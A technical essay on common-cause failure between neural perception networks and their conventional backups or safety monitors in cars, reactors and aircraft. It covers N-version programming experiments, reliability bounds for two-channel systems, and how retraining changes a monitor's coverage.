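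Responding well to uncertainty matters as much as detecting it. Uber's system repeatedly labelled the woman in Tempe as "other", its category for unknown objects. It treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Cruise's system had also lost its classification of the pedestrian just before impact, but it braked for the occupied space ahead as though a person might be there. Cruise's rule is safer, although it would cause more needless braking for things like plastic bags.

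He and Schumann use a trigger that depends less on the network's own confidence. They run their runway-steering system in a flight simulator and build a statistical map of the conditions in which each of two networks performs well. Each run takes about three minutes, so they concentrate on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. In operation, a conventional monitor checks rules derived from the map. If the active network is performing badly, the monitor switches to the other one, or to an assured fallback if neither is suitable.

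This makes the reason for each switch easier to inspect than a confidence score. But He and Schumann also describe the monitor as assuring that the chosen network performs safely, which is too strong unless the map is reliable. The map comes from a simulator, so it can be wrong about conditions that the simulator represents badly. The monitor also has to determine which part of the map applies. That depends partly on the aircraft's distance from the centre line, which the networks are meant to estimate, so the monitor needs another source for it, such as the navigation system.

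## Common-cause failure between the network and its backup

If a camera network and a lidar program each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. If they miss exactly the same obstacles, the lidar program catches nothing that the network misses. The independence premise is that a real pair is close to the first case, but this fails when one cause affects both channels.

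### How one cause reaches both channels

| What the channels share | How both can fail | What a backup without machine learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor | Low sun dazzles the camera that both use | Nothing, unless the backup has its own sensor |
| A state estimate or calibration | Both use the same wrong position for the car | Nothing |
| A map | The map puts a lane boundary in the wrong place | Nothing, unless the backup works without the map |
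| Power or a processor | A voltage dip resets both | Little, though a small program is easier to put on its own computer |
| A requirement | Nobody wrote down that a load can overhang the back of a lorry | Nothing, if both follow the same requirement |
| Training or test data | The recordings contain no snow | It removes the shared training data, but not the shared test data |
| Conditions that are hard for any method | Dense fog hides the obstacle | It helps only if the backup's method copes better with fog |

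A conventional backup reliably removes only one source of common-cause failure, the shared training set. But engineers still choose the backup's thresholds by testing it on recordings, and if those recordings contain no snow, nobody has checked either channel in snow.

Using different kinds of sensors helps most when a problem affects only one of them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of camera, lidar and radar faults, gives the example of direct sunlight blinding a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. According to the paper, redundancy can fail when the fault lies in calibration or in the software that processes the data before it reaches the channels.

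For example, both channels may rely on one stored record of which way the sensors point. If the record is wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres ahead appears almost 0.9 metres to one side of its true position, so it may seem to be outside the car's path. Each sensor still appears healthy, and the two channels agree. Similarly, a faulty program that keeps delivering an old camera frame can lead both channels to report a clear road after an obstacle has appeared.

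The San Francisco robotaxi collision involved a shared estimate of this kind. The estimate gave the wrong position for the pedestrian, which caused an error in the collision detection system but did not affect the wheel-speed check that finally stopped the car.

A simple monitor can also miss errors for reasons unrelated to shared parts. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a monitor less complex than the main perception channel can detect only some of that channel's errors. For instance, a monitor that checks only positions and speeds may accept an object with the right position but the wrong class. The car then has no redundancy for classification errors, however reliably the monitor checks positions and speeds.

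### One spike filter for three sensor units

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth, Western Australia, on a flight from Singapore to Perth. Its three air data inertial reference units supplied the flight control computers with measurements such as the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began to send intermittent false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, which injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

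Only one of the aircraft's redundant units was faulty, but the data from all of them went through the same algorithm for rejecting spikes. According to the ATSB, the algorithm was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB found that when Airbus developed the software in the early 1990s, its safety assessment did not fully consider frequent spikes.

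The QF72 nose dive was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. Investigators never established what triggered the data spikes. Ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to reveal an error this rare. The ATSB says Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it.

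Airbus uses dissimilar flight control software, but Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that this algorithm had no dissimilar backup. The accident therefore shows that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts are diverse, but it is not evidence that dissimilar software fails. A car would have the same weakness if one program cleaned up the lidar data for both the network and the backup.

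### Independent development does not guarantee independent failure

Even channels with no common parts can fail together. Engineers can keep two development teams apart so that they work independently, but the resulting programs fail independently only if a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely. This depends on the programs and the situations in which they run, and engineers have to establish it statistically.

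In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. For many years, advocates hoped that programs developed independently would fail nearly independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this hope. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

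The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.0007. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 per cent confidence. Groups of three programs, deciding by majority, failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 18 times lower than the average for a single program. With independent failures, the groups' rate would have been at most about 0.0000015, less than a twentieth of the observed rate.

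### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process, with a six-page specification and too little testing, rather than proper N-version programming. In their own study of six programs, the team removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

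Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because voting compares outputs and different faults can make two programs give wrong outputs on the same input. In their experiment, some of the faults that caused joint failures were in unrelated parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. That study's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ.

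They also reported that every correlated failure involved programs from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

The reply is convincing on the main point, mostly because of a later NASA experiment in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed the programs included one of the critics, John Kelly, and it also rejected the assumption that they fail independently. Another critic, Michael Lyu, later co-wrote a study of new data with Cai and Vouk. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

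Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for the one application they tested. They advised against relying on N-version programming for extremely high reliability, but did not claim it was useless. Littlewood and Rushby think readers have taken the evidence too negatively, since a second version can help a lot even if its failures are correlated with the first's.

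### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI systems. They combined 23 language models from several companies with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 of a million inputs, but this happened on 429. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 of these shared failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

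Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by different companies' models, even though the prompt didn't suggest an algorithm.

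Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This average overstates the protection against shared mistakes. Voting worked well against isolated faults but didn't help when most of a trio had made the same mistake. One very poor program accounted for 56 per cent of all the individual failures, and the other two programs in a trio could easily outvote it. The published figures fit a group of about 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. Any trio with two members from that group would fail on all 419, and no trio failed more often than that.

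### The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee offered a general explanation for why programs fail together. Some situations are harder than others, and a situation that makes one program fail probably has some feature that will make another fail too. They considered all the programs that a development process could produce and defined the difficulty of a situation *x*, written θ(*x*), as the share that would fail in *x*.

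If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail in situation *x* is θ(*x*)². The average over all situations is

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is positive unless every situation is equally hard, so programs from a single process fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

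Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to two different processes, A and B, such as training a network and writing a lidar program. Each process has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B,

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the average failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both. If the situations that are hard for one are easy for the other, it is negative, and the pair does better than independence predicts. The model therefore gives a reason to choose a backup with different weaknesses, which matters more than keeping the teams apart.

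For example, suppose 1 per cent of situations are hard, and each channel fails with probability 0.01 in a hard situation and 0.00001 in any other.

- One channel fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00011, or about 1.1 times in 10,000.
- Independence predicts that both fail with probability 0.00011² ≈ 0.000000012, or about 12 times in a billion.
- In fact, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01² + 0.99 × 0.00001² ≈ 0.000001, or about once in a million.

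The network and its backup fail together about 80 times more often than they would if their failures were independent overall. Within each group of situations, the two do fail independently. But when the network has failed, there is a 91 per cent chance that the situation is hard, which raises the backup's chance of failing from 0.011 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

The example assumes that the same situations are hard for both channels. If each still has 1 per cent of hard situations but they only partly coincide, the result changes a lot:

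| Share of the network's hard situations that are also hard for the backup | Joint failures per billion situations | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 83 times as many |
| Half | 501 | 41 times as many |
| One in 10 | 102 | 8 times as many |
| One in 100 | 12 | The same |
| None | 2 | About a sixth as many |

Each channel's own failure rate is the same in every row, so separate tests of the two channels could not tell these cases apart.

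The models describe averages over all the programs or networks that a process might produce, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Sampling more human-written programs requires hiring more teams, but engineers can retrain a network from different random starting weights and see which inputs it gets wrong every time.

### How often networks make the same mistakes

Researchers often report the correlation between two networks' errors. If each network fails with probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, then both fail with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). For small *p*, this is close to ρ*p* unless ρ is also tiny. In the example above, a correlation of only 0.009 accounts for the 80-fold increase. With a correlation of 0.6, the second network would prevent only about 40 per cent of the first one's failures.

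Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, found error correlations close to 0.6 in small image-recognition tasks, even between networks with separate training data, designs and training runs. They could train the networks to reduce the average correlation to zero, but this made each network less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not make the networks' errors independent.

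They also calculated how much assuming independence would reduce the testing manufacturers need, which is why manufacturers would like to assume it. If the target is at most one fatal accident in five billion kilometres, testing the whole system directly with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15 billion kilometres without such an accident. With two independent channels, either of which can prevent the accident, each needs only about 260,000 kilometres. Mobileye's claim about validating its channels separately depends on the same kind of reasoning.

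Shared errors also appear in more recent measurements, even between very different methods. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, classified land cover in an aerial image with 204 wavelength bands per pixel. They used seven neural networks and three other trained methods, including a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The overlap between two methods' errors averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 (no shared errors) to 1 (identical errors). All ten methods misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. If each method had misclassified a third of the pixels independently of the others, the expected number would be less than one.

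On those pixels, 83 per cent of the wrong answers were the same confusion between two classes. A monitor that checks for disagreement between methods would have missed most of them. When the team retrained the methods with five random seeds, every method misclassified the same 1,156 pixels each time. The team concluded that the two classes look too similar in the recorded wavelengths. If so, another algorithm will not help, because the sensor did not record the difference. But the study covers a single scene, and all ten methods learned from the same labelled pixels.

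When every network fails on the same input, the cause may be the input or something the networks have in common. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tried to distinguish these causes using images of skin lesions. Every network misclassified the same 823 images, and none of 100,000 random reshufflings of the errors produced a comparable number. A comparison with expert dermatologists suggested that the images themselves were ambiguous. A car's designers could similarly ask people to label the frames that both channels got wrong. If people can easily see the pedestrian, the sensor has probably captured enough information and the channels' methods share a weakness.

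In other tasks, models built with different methods fail more independently. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment with several kinds of model trained on small photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes. Two convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the simpler models. This is limited evidence for safety-critical systems, because the experiment used only 2,000 training images and 500 test images and did not aim for accurate models. The correlations might well be different for models that rarely fail.

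People's errors are not fully independent of networks' errors either. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with images unlike those in ordinary training data, reports an error consistency between people and networks of 0.15 to 0.45. This measure is 0 if two observers are right and wrong on the same images only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they are always right and wrong on the same images. These values are high for a safety engineer, although the paper presents them as a sign that people and machines still differ considerably. If a person and a network had equal error rates, a value of 0.15 would mean that the person also misclassifies at least 15 per cent of the images the network gets wrong. But the people in the test saw single images, and a driver watching a road has much more information.

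### A network paired with a conventional detector

None of these studies pairs a road-perception network with a detector that uses no machine learning. The closest evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues' lidar check, but it is of little use for judging whether a network and its backup would fail together. In their driving simulations, the team created the network's errors artificially, so the lidar program had to find an ordinary obstacle in a scene that had not caused the network to fail. This tests whether the backup works after an unrelated failure, but it can't provide evidence that the two fail independently, because the team built that assumption into the simulations.

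The team's test on Waymo recordings is also inconclusive, because it covered only clear weather, when joint failures are least likely. A more informative test would run the lidar program on recordings of moments when a real network missed an obstacle in fog, rain or glare.

A network may miss an overturned lorry because its training images contain few of them, but a program that measures the slope between lidar points does not rely on training images. The two should therefore be much less likely to fail together on unusual objects than in fog, which weakens both camera and lidar signals. How much the backup helps overall depends on how many of the network's errors are of each type, which the manufacturer would have to measure.

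### Defences and how to test them

Engineers can begin by removing parts that the network and its backup share. They can give the backup its own sensor, preferably one that uses a different physical principle, with its own power supply, computer and calibration. They can also design the backup to work without the map. They can then do a dependent failure analysis of what remains by drawing a graph of each channel's direct and indirect dependencies and looking for any that both share. Bansal and colleagues use a graph of this kind for software functions, but their definition of independence ignores shared sensors. A graph for common-cause analysis should therefore also include sensors, maps, requirements and test data.

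Fog and other conditions that are hard for both channels can still cause joint failures after shared parts are removed, but the car can slow down or refuse to drive in them. In the worked example, halving the network's failure rate in hard situations halves the rate of joint failures, while halving it in ordinary situations leaves the joint rate practically unchanged. If the car can recognise and avoid nine out of ten hard situations, the joint rate falls to about a tenth of its original value. This favours conservative limits on weather and visibility, provided that the car can detect when they are exceeded without relying on the sensor that the weather has impaired.

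Engineers can test a defence against shared faults by introducing one fault that affects both channels and checking whether at least one channel still keeps the car safe. For example, they might freeze a data stream, rotate the stored calibration by one degree or shift the map by half a lane. These tests show whether the defence works against a known fault, but not how often that fault occurs or whether other faults could make both channels fail.

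To measure how often the network and its backup fail together in poor visibility, engineers have to run both on recordings of the same moments. Separate test sets can't reveal joint failures. Counting disagreements can't either, because the two channels agree when both miss a pedestrian. Engineers also need an independent reference, such as human labels or later frames in which the pedestrian is close and easy to see. The case for the Runway Sign Classifier did not include a count of joint errors.

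The most useful result is the share of the network's failures in which the backup also fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this share is at most 1 per cent, engineers need about 300 genuine failures of the network, and the backup must succeed in all of them. At 1.1 failures per 10,000 situations, that requires about 2.7 million situations. Engineers could find failures faster by driving mostly in bad conditions, but they would then have to weight the results by how often those conditions occur in normal use.

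They should also report the results separately for each condition, because an average correlation can hide the dangerous cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes an example in which language models vote on whether answers are correct. When a subgroup of questions misled the models, wrong majorities became more common even though the average correlation between the models' errors fell. Similarly, two channels in a car could have almost unrelated errors overall but nearly always fail together at dusk in rain.

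Tests of this kind can uncover a dangerous dependence and support moderate claims about how rarely both channels fail, but they cannot establish independence at the failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli made this point about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They also found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. Littlewood and Rushby avoid assuming independence by asking how likely a very simple backup is to contain no dangerous faults.

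## What reliability can be claimed for the pair, and what retraining does to it

Littlewood and Rushby use the probability that a very simple backup has no dangerous faults to bound how often both channels fail. Their bound is the strongest quantitative argument for putting a simple backup beside a complex component, but it is much harder to apply to a monitor that has to perceive a road. Engineers have to measure such a monitor's coverage, the share of hazardous situations that it detects and its response averts. Each retraining of the network can change that coverage.

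### The Sizewell B protection system

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose reactor protection system one of the two researchers helped assess in the early 1990s. The system has two channels, and either can shut the reactor down by itself.

The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.001. This allows the channel to miss, on average, one in 1,000 situations that call for a shutdown. The secondary channel is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. An assessor might therefore believe that it has no design faults, though a regulator would want a probability for that belief.

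### The bound and its proof

In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, channel A is complex and channel B is simple. They call B perfect if no design fault will make it fail, however long it operates. A failure means a violation of the safety property, such as not shutting down the reactor when necessary. A channel that meets its written requirements is not perfect if those requirements are dangerously wrong. The analysis leaves out random hardware faults, which engineers can account for separately.

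Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is not perfect. The second is harder to picture, because a finished channel either has a dangerous fault or does not. One can imagine many teams building B with the same methods, with *p*_B as the share of the resulting channels that have such a fault. The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
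2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails on every demand on which A fails. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, and the demand cannot change that. If *p*_A and *p*_B are known, learning that B has a fault therefore does not change the probability that A fails on this demand. The probability of both is *p*_A × *p*_B.

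With *p*_A = 0.001 and *p*_B = 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

Engineers could not multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, because hard demands can make both channels fail. This problem does not arise in the proof, because step 3 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. The proof also assumes nothing about how A works, so A could be a neural network whose *p*_A comes from testing.

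The drawback is that the bound does not count the failures an imperfect B would avert. If B averts 99 per cent of A's failures but has one known dangerous fault, *p*_B is 1 and the bound is 0.001, the same as for A alone. A single failure during the final tests therefore invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. They consider values of *p*_B from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible for simple channels with strong evidence such as formal proofs, but concede that nobody yet has experience in assessing this probability.

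### Linked beliefs about the two channels

In practice, an assessor knows neither number. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too. Multiplying the two average estimates then gives too low a result.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the requirements are sound. If they are sound, *p*_A is 0.0001 and *p*_B is 0.001. If they are flawed, *p*_A is 0.01 and *p*_B is 0.1. The averages are about 0.001 and 0.01, as in the earlier example, and their product is about 0.000012. But the average of the products is 0.0001, over eight times as much, because flawed requirements make both channels less reliable together.

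Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability *C* that some common fault defeats both channels, which also accounts for the link between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels. The bound becomes roughly *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B, where *p*_A and *p*_B are now the assessor's averages for the two probabilities. They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, borrowing a limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common causes. The example's total is then 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving both channels to 0.0001 would reduce the product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Anyone who needs a lower figure has to justify a smaller *C*, and the previous section's evidence on shared faults makes that difficult.

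### Nearly perfect channels

Long operation without failure is surprisingly weak evidence of perfection, because a tiny probability of failure would explain it equally well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore relax the requirement. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is at most some small number ε. If *p*_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

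ε × (1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B.

The first term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect B. Setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

If a reactor places two demands a year on the channel for 50 years, an ε of 0.0001 gives the channel a 99 per cent chance of never failing. But with *p*_A = 0.001 and *p*_B = 0.01, this ε raises the system's bound from 0.00001 to about 0.00011, so keeping the bound near 0.00001 requires a much smaller ε. So does a fleet of cars. A million cars, each with one demand a year for 15 years, produce 15 million demands, and a 99 per cent chance of no failure among them requires an ε of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

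Quasi-perfection has the advantage that testing can support it. In an illustrative calculation by Zhao and colleagues, with ε at one in a million, 10 million demands without failure reduced the upper bound on *p*_B from 0.78 to 0.00014, while the bound for strict perfection stayed at 0.76. After 100,000 demands the two bounds were still nearly the same, so the advantage appears only after very long tests.

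The paper also gives bounds that hold however the assessor's beliefs about *p*_A and *p*_B are linked. Suppose the assessor is 95 per cent confident that *p*_A is below 0.00001 and equally confident that *p*_B is below 0.01, with ε at 10⁻⁷. The assessor can then be at least 90 per cent confident that the system's probability of failure is below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. But the bound on the average probability of failure is 0.05, which is too high to be useful, because in the worst case the two 5 per cent doubts coincide and the system then always fails. If the assessor is also certain that *p*_A is at most 0.001 and *p*_B at most 0.1, the bound on the average falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

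A reviewer objected that assessors may be no more willing to commit to these few numbers than to a complete probability distribution. Zhao and colleagues reply that providing the numbers is still easier, and that an assessor who can't do so should not make the claim. Their answer is reasonable, but it leaves open how many real systems could use the method.

### Monitored systems and needless alarms

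Channel A in a reactor waits for demands, but a network that drives a car works continuously and creates the dangerous situations itself. Littlewood and Rushby extend the bound to this arrangement, with B as a monitor. The rate of failures that the monitor misses is at most

*M*₁ + *F*_A × *P*₁,

where *F*_A is the rate of dangerous failures by A, *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them, and *M*₁ is the rate of missed failures due to shared mechanisms, such as a common sensor.

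A monitor also adds risk because it can intervene needlessly. The rate of needless interventions is at most *M*₂ + *F*_B × *P*₂, where *P*₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that can cause false alarms, *F*_B is how often it raises them if so, and *M*₂ again covers shared mechanisms. Engineers calculate the total risk by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes and adding the results.

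Suppose a network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, *P*₁ is 0.001 and *M*₁ is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Missed errors then cause at most 1.1 crashes per million hours. Suppose also that *P*₂ is 0.01, that an imperfect monitor brakes needlessly once in 100 hours, and that one needless stop in 100 causes a crash. Ignoring *M*₂, needless braking then adds at most one crash per million hours. The pair is still far safer than the network alone, but preventing false alarms would improve safety about as much as catching more errors.

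Littlewood and Rushby find a *P*₁ of 0.001 plausible and sufficient for a useful reduction in risk. They think *P*₂, which concerns needless interventions, may have to be as low as one in a million unless those interventions have mild consequences or testing shows that they are rare.

### Whether a monitor that perceives the world can be perfect

In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. When the aircraft exceeded that rate, the monitor wrongly flagged a data bus failure and triggered a reset.

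The monitor did what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor can be perfect at checking a property, but that the idea of perfection doesn't apply to how well the property indicates the event that matters. How well it does so varies with the situation, so engineers have to treat it as a matter of reliability.

The same distinction applies to the lidar check in Perception Simplex. Engineers might prove that the code correctly calculates the slopes between laser points, but not that every obstacle produces a measurable slope in fog. If "perfect" means that the lidar program detects every obstacle in all weather, engineers already know it is imperfect, so under the original bound it adds nothing to the reliability that can be claimed for the pair.

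One way to give the monitor credit is to separate the two sources of error. Let *q* be the share of the network's dangerous errors that the monitored property does not reveal. If the response always works when the monitor raises an alarm, the rate of missed errors is at most *M*₁ + *F*_A × (*P*₁ + *q*). With the earlier numbers and a *q* of 5 per cent, this limit rises from 1.1 to about 51 per million hours. Removing every remaining doubt about the code would lower the limit by only 2 per cent, because nearly all of it comes from *q*.

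A monitor supports a much stronger reliability claim if it checks a number it can read directly. The torque limiter in the lane-keeping example compares the commanded torque with a limit of 3 newton metres, so *q* is zero for the requirement to stay below that limit.

Choosing a better property to monitor can also reduce *q*. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer checked for low fuel, but the warning system disregarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring the distribution of fuel between the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. Road perception has no obvious equivalent, because the property that matters is whether the car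 is about to hit something, and nobody can measure that as directly as the fuel in a tank.

### Why coverage belongs to the pair

Engineers who cannot credibly claim that the monitor is perfect have to measure its coverage, the share of the main component's errors that it catches. Popov and Strigini (2010) show in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* that coverage is an average over the errors the main component makes, so it is undefined until somebody specifies that component, or at least a population of possible components. Engineers therefore cannot test the monitor thoroughly once and then estimate the pair's failure rate by multiplying the share of errors it missed by each new network's error rate.

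Suppose a lidar monitor averts 99 per cent of a network's errors in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, and that 1 per cent of driving is in fog. Weighting by driving time gives a coverage of 98.5 per cent, but if half of the network's errors happen in fog, the true figure is 74.5 per cent. The same monitor would have a different coverage if it were paired with a network that had a different mix of errors.

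Retraining changes the mix. Suppose that it halves the number of errors that would lead to a crash if nothing intervened:

| Per 1,000 km | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-bound errors | 10 | 5 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 90% | 70% |
| Errors averted | 9 | 3.5 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1.5 |

Retraining halves the network's own failures, but the car crashes 50 per cent more often. An engineer who still used the coverage figure from before retraining would have predicted 0.5 crashes, a third of the actual 1.5.

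A fall in coverage can be harmless. If retraining had removed five of the nine errors that the monitor could avert and changed nothing else, coverage would have fallen to 80 per cent, but there would still have been one crash. Crashes rise only if the new network makes errors that the old one did not, or repeats old errors more often, and the monitor misses them. Popov and Strigini state that a change to a component is guaranteed not to make the system worse only if the component still succeeds wherever it succeeded before. Engineers can seldom guarantee this for a network, because retraining adjusts all the weights together.

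The same reasoning limits what engineers can learn from artificial errors. Popov and Strigini accept that exposing a computer to intense radiation can give a good estimate of its coverage against cosmic rays, because the radiation causes the same kinds of faults, only more often. But inserted design faults and artificial errors in a network may be nothing like real ones.

### A simulated car at five stages of training

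Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A single neural network drove the car, and the team saved copies of it at five stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar, a sensor the network did not have. It tracked objects between consecutive measurements, estimated their relative speed and braked if the car was getting too close to one.

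The team tested each version of the network in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The team then replayed the drive and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. The limit also meant that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one.

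The table gives the results for the default traffic and for twice as many vehicles. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Training stage | Default: network alone | Default: coverage | Default: with monitor | More vehicles: network alone | More vehicles: coverage | More vehicles: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
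| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

At all four traffic levels, the network alone was safest at stage 5, but the car with the monitor was safest at stage 2. The difference was largest with more vehicles, where the crash rate fell by 26 per cent from stage 2 to stage 5 for the network alone but rose by 18 per cent for the monitored car. Averaged over all traffic levels, the monitored car had 0.174 crashes per kilometre at stage 5. Using the coverage from stage 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

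The fall in coverage is more convincing than the rise in crashes. Each traffic level has only 600 scenarios per network, with at most one crash per scenario, so the difference between crash rates of 0.120 and 0.125 in default traffic could easily be due to chance. Training also helped overall, since the monitored car crashed less often at stage 5 than at stage 1 in every level of traffic.

The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than a real product would, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to one. The monitor was also unrealistic, because it raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds. A usable monitor would have to be less sensitive, and its coverage might change differently with training. The experiment does show that the effect can occur with an ordinary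 learning algorithm and reasonable sensors, so a safety case that relies on coverage staying the same needs evidence that it will.

The team also considers using the monitor's alarms to train the network. This would probably first remove the errors that the monitor detects, so the monitor's coverage would fall. The car might still become safer, as long as the training did not add errors that the monitor misses.

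### What to retest after retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. Not all of the evidence expires, however. Some of it concerns parts that retraining leaves alone, and some holds for any network:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Separate memory and fixed time slots | Still valid, if the configuration and hardware are unchanged |
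| A cap on torque or speed | Still valid |
| Proof that the monitor's code meets its specification | Still valid |
| A Simplex proof based on the recoverable set | Still valid, if its assumptions still hold |
| Proofs about the network's own outputs | Repeat for the new weights |
| The network's rate of dangerous errors | Measure again |
| The monitor's coverage | Measure again, with the new network's errors |
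| The rate of needless interventions | Measure again |
| Confidence thresholds and novelty detectors | Check again, and retrain or adjust if necessary |

After retraining, the hybrid that replaces the ACAS Xu tables needs new proofs, because its engineers chose which table entries to keep by checking particular networks. With new weights, the old selection might omit an entry that the aircraft now needs. Retraining can also change the rate of needless interventions, even if the monitor stays the same. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a network might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard.

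After retraining, the probability that the code is imperfect still holds in the bound on monitored systems, but *F*_A and *q* must be measured again. Evidence that a channel is quasi-perfect carries over only in some systems. In a reactor, the demands come from the plant, so replacing channel A does not change what channel B has to handle. In a car, many of the demands on the monitor come from the network's own errors, so a monitor that was quasi-perfect beside the old network may not be beside the new one.

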